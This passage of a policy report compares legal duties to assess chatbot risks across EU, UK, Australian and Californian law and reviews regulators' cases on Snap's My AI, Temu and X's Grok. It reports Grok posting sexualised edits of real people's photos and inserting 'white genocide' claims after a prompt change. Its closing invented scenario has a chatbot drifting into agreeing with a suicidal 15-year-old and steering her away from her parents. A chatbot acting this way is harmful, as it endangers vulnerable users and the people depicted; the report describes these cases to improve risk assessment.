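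### ChatGPT's designation and its starting date

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI assistant that the Commission designated under these rules. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT can answer by searching the web and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons).

OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that this number covers only ChatGPT's search function. The Commission publishes the figure without endorsing OpenAI's calculation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Counting only search users could matter for the example service, which has 60 million monthly users in the EU. If only 40 million of them used its web search, the provider could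 argue that it was below the threshold.

Whether the designation covers chats that involve no search is still an open question. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covered the social network but not private messages. They also expect that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the assessment, because ChatGPT recently began showing advertisements in Europe.

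The designation also affects OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Under Recital 118, when a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine, the provider's corresponding AI Act duties should count as fulfilled unless the model carries significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could rely on this for risks to elections, which the DSA lists. It would be much harder to do so for biological weapons or loss of control, so one assessment is unlikely to satisfy both laws.

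News reports disagree about when OpenAI's new duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) and Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) both give the end of November 2026, PPC Land gives the end of December, and the European Commission gives "by January 2027". Under Article 33(6) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The Commission took its decision on 31 August, so the end of November is a month too early. If it notified OpenAI the same day, the four months end on 31 December 2026, and the duties begin at the turn of the year. A later notification would delay the start by the same number of days. The Commission's announcement does not give the notification date, so 31 December is the prudent deadline for OpenAI's first assessment.

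### The Online Safety Act and "suitable and sufficient"

The UK's Online Safety Act requires providers of search services and user-to-user services to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. A user-to-user service is one where people can come across what other users post. If children are likely to use either kind of service, the provider must make a second assessment, of content that is harmful to children, including content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

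The Online Safety Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, a phrase taken from long-standing rules on how British employers assess risks at work. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it lists what an assessment must take into account, including who uses the service, how its algorithms work and how its design affects the risk. Roughly, an assessment is suitable if it deals with the particular service, so one copied from a competitor would fail. It is sufficient if its depth matches the size and complexity of the risk.

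Ofcom's guidance turns the duty into four steps:

1. The provider works out which kinds of illegal content it has to assess, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and encouragement of suicide. It also consults Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which list the features of a service that make each kind more likely.
2. It estimates the likelihood and impact of each kind and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high.
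3. It chooses safeguards, puts them in place and records what it did. Some of them are organisational. In an open letter about generative AI, Ofcom gives the example of making a named person accountable for compliance.
4. It reports on the assessment internally, reviews it and keeps it up to date.

The guidance also divides evidence into core and enhanced inputs. Every provider should use the core inputs, which include the Risk Profiles, users' complaints, past incidents, evidence of how well existing safeguards work, and data about users, such as their ages. Services with several risk factors and large services, which Ofcom defines as those with more than 7 million monthly UK users, should normally also use enhanced inputs, such as product tests, independent experts' views, commissioned research and consultation with users.

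With 10 million weekly users in the UK, the example service would need both. Complaints, a core input, are likely to be weak evidence for a chatbot. A stranger can report a social network post that glorifies starvation, but only the person who asked for a fasting plan in a private chat sees the answer, and that person may be pleased with it. The provider would have to rely more on product tests and expert advice.

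The provider of a service that newly comes within the Act has three months to complete its first assessment. After that, the provider must assess any significant change to the design or operation of the service before making it, and Ofcom expects a review at least once a year.

### The gap for chatbots in UK online safety law

Only two of the features that bring a chatbot within the Act trigger the duties to assess risk. One is web search, which can make the chatbot a search service. The other is sharing between users, as on Character.AI, where people create chatbots for others to talk to. A chatbot that can generate pornography must have effective age checks, but its provider does not have to assess risk for that reason alone.

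Even a chatbot within the Act may produce answers that are outside it. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that section 55 defines user-generated content as content that another user may encounter, and other users do not normally encounter a private chat. For search services, section 57 covers content that people may encounter in search results. The fasting plan might count as search content if the example service built it from web pages it had just found, but probably not if the model wrote it without searching. Ofcom takes a broader view and treats the output of chatbots that users make for one another as regulated content, which Rei-Anderson considers questionable.

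Ministers can now narrow this gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act through regulations, without another Act of Parliament. The consultation that opened on 8 December 2026 is about which services the regulations should cover and what their providers should have to do. It also covers image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport will close it on 26 January 2027 and plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Providers would then have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content. Those that failed to do so could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

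The government argues for the change because two chatbots with similar risks can currently have different protections. Rei-Anderson doubts that simply extending the Act would work, because its duties concern how content spreads between people, and a chatbot can do harm without spreading anything. A duty to find illegal content could also push providers to monitor private conversations.

The proposals are also limited to illegal content. The Act lists content that encourages an eating disorder as harmful to children, but such content is usually legal. Unless the regulations go further, the provider of a chatbot that answers only from its own model would still have no duty under the Act to assess the risk of giving a 14-year-old the fasting plan.

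### Australia and California

In Australia, industry bodies draft online safety codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers and enforces them. Codes registered in September 2025 took effect in March 2026 and apply to generative AI services and to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. They aim to keep children away from sexual and very violent material and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Providers of companion chatbots must assess the risk that the chatbot will produce such material, and providers of riskier chatbots must check users' ages or block the material. Because the codes cover material that is legal for adults, they can apply to the fasting plan, which the UK proposals probably would not cover. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

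California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles Article 55 of the AI Act but relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must also publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new model. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

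SB 243, also in force in California since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to take specific precautions rather than carry out a general risk assessment. They must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may include a general-purpose chatbot with a memory. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

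### The duties compared

The table lists these duties with the two from the previous section. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover or revenue. Where a cell gives both a sum and a percentage, the maximum is whichever amount is higher.

| Regime | Who must assess | Object | Trigger | Timing | Whose harm | Required evidence | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
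| EU product safety, Article 9 | Manufacturer | Consumer product (disputed for a browser chatbot) | Placing it on the market | Before launch, then kept up to date | Consumers | Risk analysis, plus any test results and standards used | None; authorities can ask for the file | Set by each member state |
| EU and UK GDPR, Article 35 | Controller | Processing of personal data | Likely high risk to people's rights | Before processing; review when the risk changes | People whose rights the processing affects | Description, necessity, risks and safeguards; people's views where appropriate | Not required | EU: €10 million or 2%; UK: £8.7 million or 2% |
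| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model provider | Model with systemic risk | Most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Under the Code, before release and throughout the model's life | The public, on a large scale | State-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial tests | Under the Code, summaries where needed to address the risks | €15 million or 3% |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Provider of a designated service | Service and related systems | 45 million monthly EU users and designation | Four months after notification, then yearly and before critical new functions | Users and society in the EU | No fixed list; yearly independent audit | Yes, after the audit, with confidential parts removed | 6% |
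| UK Online Safety Act | Provider of a user-to-user or search service | Service | Coming within the Act | Within three months, then before significant changes; yearly review | People in the UK, with a separate assessment for children | Core inputs; enhanced inputs for large or riskier services | Summary, for the largest categorised services only | £18 million or 10% |
| Australian codes | Provider of a companion chatbot | Chatbot's risk of producing restricted material | Offering it to people in Australia | Before launch and when changes raise the risk | Children | Assessment of the chatbot's features, users and safeguards | Not generally required | A$49.5 million |
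| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Model | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | By release; regular summaries to the state on internal use | The public, in catastrophes | Assessment under the developer's own framework | Framework and summary of the assessment | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | Operator (no general assessment) | Companion chatbot | Offering it to people in California | Continuous precautions; yearly reports from July 2027 | Users, especially minors | Evidence-based ways of measuring suicidal thoughts | Suicide and self-harm protocol | Private claims: actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

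## Assessments that regulators have accepted and rejected

Regulators' decisions show how thorough a risk assessment has to be in practice. The closest precedent for a chatbot provider concerns My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found four versions of the chatbot's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) inadequate, then accepted a fifth and gave detailed reasons.

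### Snap's first four DPIAs

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, built My AI on OpenAI's technology and released it to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. Before the general release, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users were aged 13 to 17.

Snap finished the first DPIA three days before launch and had written three more by 26 May. When the ICO informally asked to see the DPIA, Snap declined, saying it was still updating the document, and the ICO had to issue a formal notice to get it.

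The risk assessment in these versions was a short table. Each row named a risk and rated its likelihood, severity and overall level, without explanation. Snap wrote that the general risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, and it rated the risk to this group as probable in likelihood, significant in severity and high overall. Snap listed the safeguards in a second table, where it recorded that the residual risk to teenagers was still high and that it accepted that risk.

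In October 2023 the ICO told Snap that, in its provisional view, the DPIAs fell short on all four items that the law requires:

- **Description.** Snap had not explained how it used conversations to select advertisements, how long it kept each kind of data, or what sensitive data users were likely to share.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** Snap had compared My AI with a search engine without asking whether people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box.
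- **Risks.** Snap had not assessed the risks of advertising to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of users failing to understand what a new technology did with their data.
- **Safeguards.** The first two versions contained no extra safeguard for teenagers, despite the "compounded" risk. All four relied on internal policies that supposedly came close to eliminating the risk of somebody tracking conversations, but Snap did not describe the policies. The first three also relied on a notice telling users not to share confidential information. Snap later moved that instruction to a support page without recording why.

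The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA.

The high rating for teenagers caused a separate problem, because Snap had launched My AI without the consultation that a high residual risk requires. Snap answered that the rating was a clerical error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that Snap had rated the risk as medium in a series of meetings just before launch, and that nobody had noticed the wrong word being carried from one version to the next. The ICO noted that Snap's account contained inconsistencies and that such an important mistake had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous", but it accepted the explanation.

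Even if the explanation is true, it is a good argument for writing down the reasons for each rating. If the table had included a paragraph on why the risk to teenagers was medium, the word "high" beside it would have looked wrong to any reader.

### What the fifth DPIA added

Snap sent the ICO a fifth version of its risk assessment on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after launching the chatbot. The ICO concluded in its decision of 21 May 2024 that this version complied with the law.

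Snap's assessment traced a message from the user through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It said that OpenAI received, along with each question, the user's recent messages, summaries of earlier conversations, the personality the user had chosen for the chatbot, the user's city or region, and whether the user was under 18. It described text and image conversations separately because they took different routes. If a question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, Snap passed the question and the answer to Microsoft with an identifier that Microsoft could not use for profiling.

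Snap also gave user numbers, explained which employees could read conversations, and stated how long it kept each kind of data. It kept most conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account, but kept technical data about each question for only 180 days. The ICO considered that Snap could not have assessed the risks without these retention periods, since a security breach exposes far more about a person if the company holds years of conversations.

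The fifth DPIA identified seven risks:

1. My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers.
2. Users may share sensitive data, or data about criminal offences, which would make any leak or misuse more harmful.
3. Somebody may gain access to conversations or use them without authorisation.
4. Users aged 13 to 17 may share too much, or rely on My AI too heavily for answers, entertainment or emotional support, and become isolated or lonely.
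5. Users who do not pay, and so cannot remove My AI from the top of their chat list, may wrongly assume that it processes their data even if they never use it.
6. Even an approximate location, combined with what a user writes, may help to identify the user and expose them to physical harm.
7. Conversations may contain data about other people, who never chose to use My AI.

The first risk bears on whether a DPIA should cover every harmful answer or only harms connected with the use of personal data. Snap's DPIA included misleading answers in general. The ICO did not object, but it did not rule that the law required this. A cautious provider might also cover misleading answers in general, at least briefly, and refer to its product safety file for the detail.

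For each risk, Snap explained where it came from and rated its likelihood and severity. It then read the overall level from a matrix recommended by the ICO, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Next it listed the safeguards, explained how much each one helped, and rated the residual risk. The ICO reports the full set of ratings for four entries:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | Residual risk |
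|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 13 to 17 see unsuitable content or advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Users aged 13 to 17 do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
| Users share sensitive data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

"Probable" and "significant" produce a high risk in the first two rows but only a medium risk in the last. In the last row, "probable" may describe the chance that people will share sensitive data, not the chance that they will suffer harm as a result. If so, in the terms of ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, Snap rated P1 where it needed P1 × P2. The ICO accepted the entry without comment. An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by stating which event each likelihood refers to.

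Snap assessed the risks to users aged 13 to 17 separately, going through all 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing online services for children. It also described safeguards for these users. Snap instructed the model to suit its answers to the user's declared age or the age Snap had inferred, whichever was lower. A notice advised teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and other controls made it less useful for cheating on homework.

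The fifth version, unlike the earlier ones, also listed safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected, with its reasons. The ICO treated this as evidence of how thorough the analysis was. Recording such reasons is useful for any provider. If the provider of the example service leaves its memory feature on for 14-year-olds, a written reason lets a regulator judge the decision and helps the provider notice if the reason stops being true.

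### What the ICO left undecided

The ICO asked whether Snap had exercised reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry, a test it took from the High Court's judgment in *Bridges*. It repeatedly declined to say whether Snap's conclusions were correct, and it warned that its decision was not an endorsement. It made no finding on whether Snap could justify how long it kept conversations, on what the public expects free online services to do with personal data, or on whether Snap had a valid legal basis for its processing.

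The regulator should have looked more closely at Snap's prediction that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with traditional online services. Snap had designed My AI as an "AI best friend", and the fourth risk it listed was that teenagers might share too much. Both predictions could be true if adults were cautious and teenagers were not, but a regulator testing Snap's conclusions would have asked for data. For example, Snap could have compared samples of My AI conversations and Snapchat searches and counted how many of each mentioned health or sex.

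The ICO also made no final finding that the first four versions had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. Snap ran My AI for almost nine months while relying on assessments that the regulator had provisionally judged inadequate, then resolved the matter by writing a better one. That outcome gives other companies a weak incentive to get the first version right.

### Temu and the test purchases

The European Commission went further in its case against Temu, an online marketplace, by comparing Temu's estimate of risk with the Commission's own evidence. Temu averaged 93.7 million monthly users in the EU (Fortune, 2025), enough to bring it under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to diligently assess the risk of illegal products.

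*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace, such as public reports and tests. It seriously underestimated how often consumers would come across illegal products. It did not properly examine how the design of its service could spread those products, for instance through automated recommendations.

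The evidence on frequency came largely from a mystery shopping exercise, in which an independent testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limit or had small parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and product safety authorities had also recorded high rates of illegal goods in the categories tested.

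Temu could have found similar problems itself. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, filed complaints against Temu in May 2024, five months before the assessment. In February 2025 BEUC published tests of toys from Temu that contained phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, at up to 240 times the legal limit.

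The Commission chose which product categories to test, so the failure rate for chargers in the test purchases does not show what share of all Temu's products is illegal, or how often a typical shopper comes across an illegal product. But it is enough to contradict a low estimate for chargers. An official quoted in Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* said the case was about whether Temu had the means to detect and stop illegal products, not about "100 or 200" of them.

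The design features at issue included a programme that pays influencers commission on the sales they bring in. Catalina Goanta, a researcher at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had never previously recognised influencer marketing as a risk factor under this part of the Act. The promotion may happen on another company's social network, so an assessment that covers only the provider's own website can miss a cause of harm.

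### Temu's objection and its action plan

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. Its spokesperson told Jahangir that the case concerned the company's first assessment under the Act, in 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

This argument has some merit, because the duty was new to Temu and a company that improves quickly has a fair claim to a smaller fine. But the improvement doesn't make the 2024 assessment adequate, and the European Commission had also taken an interim assessment from 2025 into account. Snap resolved the matter by rewriting its assessment, but Temu rewrote its own and still received a penalty, so a provider may not be able to repair a poor assessment after a regulator asks for it.

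Temu said in May that it was considering its options. Slaughter and May pointed out that Temu could appeal to the EU's General Court, as X had already done after the Commission fined it €120 million over transparency failures.

The Act also required Temu to submit a plan for correcting the breach, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu undertook to:

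- analyse the risks of its own platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards reduce them;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods;
- look at how sellers manipulate its features to promote such goods.

EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to carry out the plan. The company must also produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

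### Why a marketplace case matters for chatbots

ChatGPT now falls under the same article of the Digital Services Act as Temu, and a chatbot provider could easily make the same mistakes. It might cite published research on language models, or the model developer's test results, without testing its own service with its own filters, memory and users. If the provider of the example service wrote that "language models sometimes give unsafe diet advice", that would be as general as Temu's information about online shopping.

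Outsiders can check a chatbot provider's estimates much as the Commission checked Temu's. Suppose the provider of the example service estimates that when a 14-year-old asks how to lose weight quickly, one conversation in 10,000 ends with a plan for a long fast. A regulator sets up test accounts with a stated age of 14, holds 300 such conversations and receives six fasting plans. If the provider's estimate were right, the chance of receiving even one would be about 3%. Six plans suggest a rate of about 2%, which is 200 times the provider's estimate. The provider could reply that real teenagers do not write like the testers, but it would need conversations from real teenagers to support that.

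The Commission's third criticism also applies, because a chatbot's design can make harm more likely, as a marketplace's recommendations can. The example service might remember that a user wants to lose weight and raise the subject again a week later, or end each answer about dieting by offering a stricter plan. An assessor who examined only the model's answers to single questions would miss both.

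A chatbot is harder to test than a charger. A charger passes or fails a published electrical test, but no such test exists for advice about fasting, and two doctors might disagree about the same answer. A chatbot's answer also depends on the user's earlier messages, so a testing organisation can't be sure of seeing what other users see, as it can when it buys a charger. A regulator would therefore need more conversations and expert judges, and the provider would have more grounds to dispute the result.

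### Ofcom's review of 104 assessments

Snap and Temu are single cases, but Ofcom has looked for faults across a whole industry. In 2025 it collected 104 records of risk assessments under the Online Safety Act. They filled more than 10,000 pages, or roughly 100 pages each, so most of the companies had not simply skipped the work. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports notable problems all the same and asks for improvement in five areas. For a chatbot that comes within the Act, they could mean the following:

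- **Assess all kinds of illegal and harmful content.** A provider worried about self-harm still has to assess fraud and terrorism.
- **Improve the analysis of features and other characteristics.** The assessment should explain how web search or memory changes each risk.
- **Demonstrate confidence in controls.** The provider needs evidence that a filter works, such as the share of harmful answers it missed in a test.
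- **Base decisions on relevant evidence.** Each rating should refer to the tests, complaints or research that support it.
- **Put appropriate governance in place.** Somebody with enough authority should be accountable for the assessment and for acting on it.

Ofcom had serious concerns about the risk assessments of 11 platforms, including Snapchat, and all 11 sent revised versions or further information. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) says that its enforcement team secured a material improvement in Snapchat's assessment of illegal content, and that Snapchat must now adopt a broad range of safety measures to match the risks it has identified.

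Under the Online Safety Act, the safeguards a provider needs depend partly on how it rates its own risks, so a rating that is too low can spare it the cost of safeguards. Chatbot providers, like other providers, therefore have a reason to choose "low" when the evidence is unclear, which gives regulators a reason to read the low ratings first.

In April 2026 Ofcom began a second, more selective round, sending binding notices to 30 providers, covering 43 of the largest and riskiest services, and demanding more than 70 assessments by 31 July. Companies must answer such notices accurately, completely and on time, and Ofcom has already fined several that did not. It has also said it will take enforcement action against providers that fail to make the improvements it asked for.

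### Grok and the assessment before launch

Snap and Temu had written risk assessments, but the cases that regulators opened against X in January 2026 raise the question of whether the company assessed a new feature at all before releasing it. X had built Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI, into its social network. Around the turn of the year, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

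Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, partly to establish whether X had updated its risk assessments before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether it had sent the Commission a special assessment before introducing Grok's functions.

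A missing assessment is easier to prove than a bad one, because the regulator can compare the date of the document with the date of the launch and doesn't have to estimate the true risk or argue about methods. It is harder to show that the provider needed a new assessment. Under the Digital Services Act, that depends on whether the function was likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. In this case, a provider would have a weak argument that the image editor was only a small addition to a chatbot that could already create pictures, because a tool that lets anyone alter a stranger's photograph and publish it in the same thread creates an obvious danger of sexual abuse. X also restricted the tool quickly, which suggests that the safeguard was available before launch.

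A provider can protect itself by writing a short note on every new feature, even when it concludes that no full assessment is necessary. For the example service, the note on a new image editor would take an hour or two to write. If it described who could appear in the pictures and who would see them, it would probably show that the editor needed a full assessment.

### Defects that recur

Several faults recur in cases involving different companies and laws. The table lists each fault with an invented equivalent from the example service.

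| Defect | Where regulators raised it | Equivalent in the example service |
|---|---|---|
| General information in place of evidence about the service | Temu's 2024 assessment; Ofcom's review | A list of studies on language models, but no tests of the chatbot itself |
| Ratings without reasons | Snap's first four DPIAs | "Eating disorders: medium", with no account of who asks about dieting or what they do with the answers |
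| Design features left out | Temu's recommendations and influencer programme; Ofcom's review | No analysis of memory or suggested follow-up questions |
| Safeguards without evidence that they work | Snap's undescribed policies; Ofcom's review | "A filter blocks fasting plans", with no figure for how many get through |
| A higher risk to children but no extra safeguards | Snap's first two DPIAs | A high rating for ages 13 to 17, with the same settings as for adults |
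| A document that no longer matches the product | Snap's notice to users | Test results from a model that the provider has since replaced |
| A serious error that nobody catches | Snap's "high" rating, repeated in four versions | A final version that no senior person has read |
| No assessment before a major change | The question in both investigations of X | A new image editor, released before anyone considers its misuse |

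A careful reader can find most of these defects from the assessment alone, but the Commission needed evidence from chargers and toys sold on the marketplace to show how inaccurate Temu's low estimate was.

### Whether good paperwork is enough

A provider could correct every defect in the table and still offer a dangerous chatbot. The Snap decision supports this objection. From Snap's documents, written answers and a hearing, the ICO could see that Snap had explained why a risk was low, but it made no finding that the risk was low. A company with skilled lawyers and a large compliance team can write a detailed, well-reasoned assessment based on a wrong figure, and may find that easier than changing a popular product.

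Writing a proper risk assessment can lead to changes in the product. Snap introduced a clearer notice for My AI's users in December 2023, and by February 2024 parents could switch the chatbot off on a teenager's account. Snap made both changes after the ICO had threatened an order, so the threat may have mattered more than writing the assessment. It is also hard to say how much either change reduced harm, since a notice protects only people who read it.

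A company's risk assessment can be used against it if the law separately requires safeguards that work. On 17 November 2026, the European Commission announced a second case against the online marketplace Temu, this time over its safeguards (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu had itself identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories but did not prioritize them for physical checks. It also often failed to follow up on spot-check results and had not increased inspections as listings grew. These findings are preliminary, and Temu disputes them. Its spokesperson said it expects an "amicable resolution" (AsiaOne, *EU charges Temu for not doing enough to stop illegal product sales*, 2026).

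If the Commission confirms its findings, Temu could face a second fine, based partly on its own list of high-risk categories. That remedy depends on a regulator checking what happens outside the document, so the objection still holds wherever the authority only reads what the provider sends. An authority could address much of the objection by asking for the evidence behind a few important ratings and repeating some of the tests. For the example service, it might ask for the conversations that led the provider to rate the risk of fasting plans as low, have a doctor read a sample, and put the same questions to the model now in use.

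## Describing the service and listing the harms it could cause

A regulator can repeat a provider's tests only if the assessment identifies exactly which chatbot the provider tested. The provider therefore starts by describing the service, which also helps it find possible harms.

### Drawing the boundary

The description should cover everything that affects what a user reads or hears, and every place the user's words go. Changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, can change a chatbot's answers overnight without retraining. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. The paper uses this episode to illustrate how a company could steer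 users by altering a system prompt or a model's training. If a description names only the model version, a reader cannot tell that the prompt has changed.

Under the Code of Practice, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must give the AI Office the system prompt and describe each version of the model on the market. The signatory must also explain how people use the model and how the signatory expects them to use it.

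The example service's provider trained the model itself with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the AI Act's threshold. The service has 60 million monthly users in the EU, all of whom use web search. The table gives the other details, all of them invented.

| Part | What the example service has | A change that would void the description |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One model, fixed on 1 October | A new version, or more training of this one |
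| System prompt | Instructions on tone, refusals and users under 18 | Any edit to those instructions |
| Memory | Summaries of past chats, on by default from age 13 | Storing new kinds of facts about users |
| Web search | The model decides when to search | A new search supplier, or a new rule on when to search |
| Voice | Live conversation with no time limit | A new voice that sounds more affectionate |
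| Tools | Reads connected files; creates and edits pictures | Permission to send messages or buy things |
| Filters | One checks each user message, another each reply | A different cut-off for blocking |
| Age rules | Users enter a date of birth, which nobody checks | A lower minimum age, or a real age check |
| Companies that receive data | A cloud host, a search supplier and a firm that reviews flagged chats | Any new recipient, such as an advertiser |

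Web search needs a detailed entry because two legal regimes depend on it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT decides when to search, and cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. A single conversation can therefore include both answers based on a search and answers the model wrote without one. The provider should record what triggers a search and how often one happens, or it cannot tell which answers a search-based duty covers.

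### Which laws apply to the example service

All the EU and UK assessment duties for general-purpose chatbots apply to this service:

- **Product safety.** The EU Regulation applies if the Commission is right that software is a product. In the UK it reaches the service only in Northern Ireland.
- **Data protection.** The provider handles health data on a large scale, so it needs a DPIA under both the GDPR and the UK GDPR.
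- **AI Act.** The provider trained a model above the threshold, so Article 55 applies.
- **Digital Services Act.** The search function has more than 45 million monthly EU users. The examples that follow assume that the Commission has designated it.
- **Online Safety Act.** Web search makes the chatbot a search service, and because teenagers use it, the provider must also assess content harmful to children.

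If the provider removed web search, its duties under the last two laws would probably end, even though a conversation about suicide could be just as dangerous. The provider should therefore list the harms first and then decide which law covers each one.

### When the description expires

The Code requires signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Events that call for an updated report include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A provider that deliberately makes such a change to the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

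Changes in use are the easiest to overlook because they can happen without anyone at the company doing anything. If the example service became popular with 14-year-olds who wanted somebody to talk to at night, the description of its users would be wrong even though the software was the same. The provider could set a trigger in advance to catch this, such as a doubling in the share of under-18s' voice conversations that last more than an hour.

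### Where to look for harms

An assessor can start from what people use the service for, who they are, how they might misuse it and how its design could contribute to harm.

Surveys help with the first two. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of child users use chatbots daily. It gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17 instead, but the difference matters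 little for a service open to users from age 13.

If 800,000 of the example service's weekly UK users were aged 13 to 17, and the 9% figure held for them, about 72,000 teenagers would be using it for company. The survey does not show that any of them come to harm, but with that many using it this way, the provider should not describe its product to regulators as only a homework and search tool.

Young adults also use chatbots for support. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that two in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". A provider therefore cannot assume that distrust will stop people from confiding in a chatbot. News is another common use among UK adults, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), so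 the provider has reason to consider possible harms to elections and public debate.

Surveys of users don't capture harm to people who don't use the chatbot. Ofcom mentions reports of people using chatbots to imitate real people, including the dead, and to create material meant to upset or harass others. The victims may never have used the chatbot themselves. Publishers can also be harmed, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

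For design features, the assessor can go through the description row by row and ask what each feature makes easier. Voice chat without a time limit allows a conversation to last all night. Memory lets the chatbot return to a painful subject that the user had dropped.

### A suicidal 15-year-old, step by step

An entry such as "self-harm" is too vague to test. A scenario is more useful because it sets out a chain of events from the chatbot's behaviour to an injury. The Code requires scenarios for each systemic risk but leaves their number and detail to the signatory. This one is invented:

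1. A 15-year-old girl joins with her real date of birth and uses the example service for maths homework.
2. She begins to write about being left out at school. The memory stores a summary, and in later chats the chatbot asks about her friends.
3. One night she switches to voice and talks for three hours. Early on, she says she wishes she were dead. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line and urges her to tell an adult.
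4. She says her parents would be angry. Over the next two hours the chatbot stops repeating its advice and starts to agree with her, and it tells her that it understands her better than they do.
5. She had thought about waking her mother, but decides not to.
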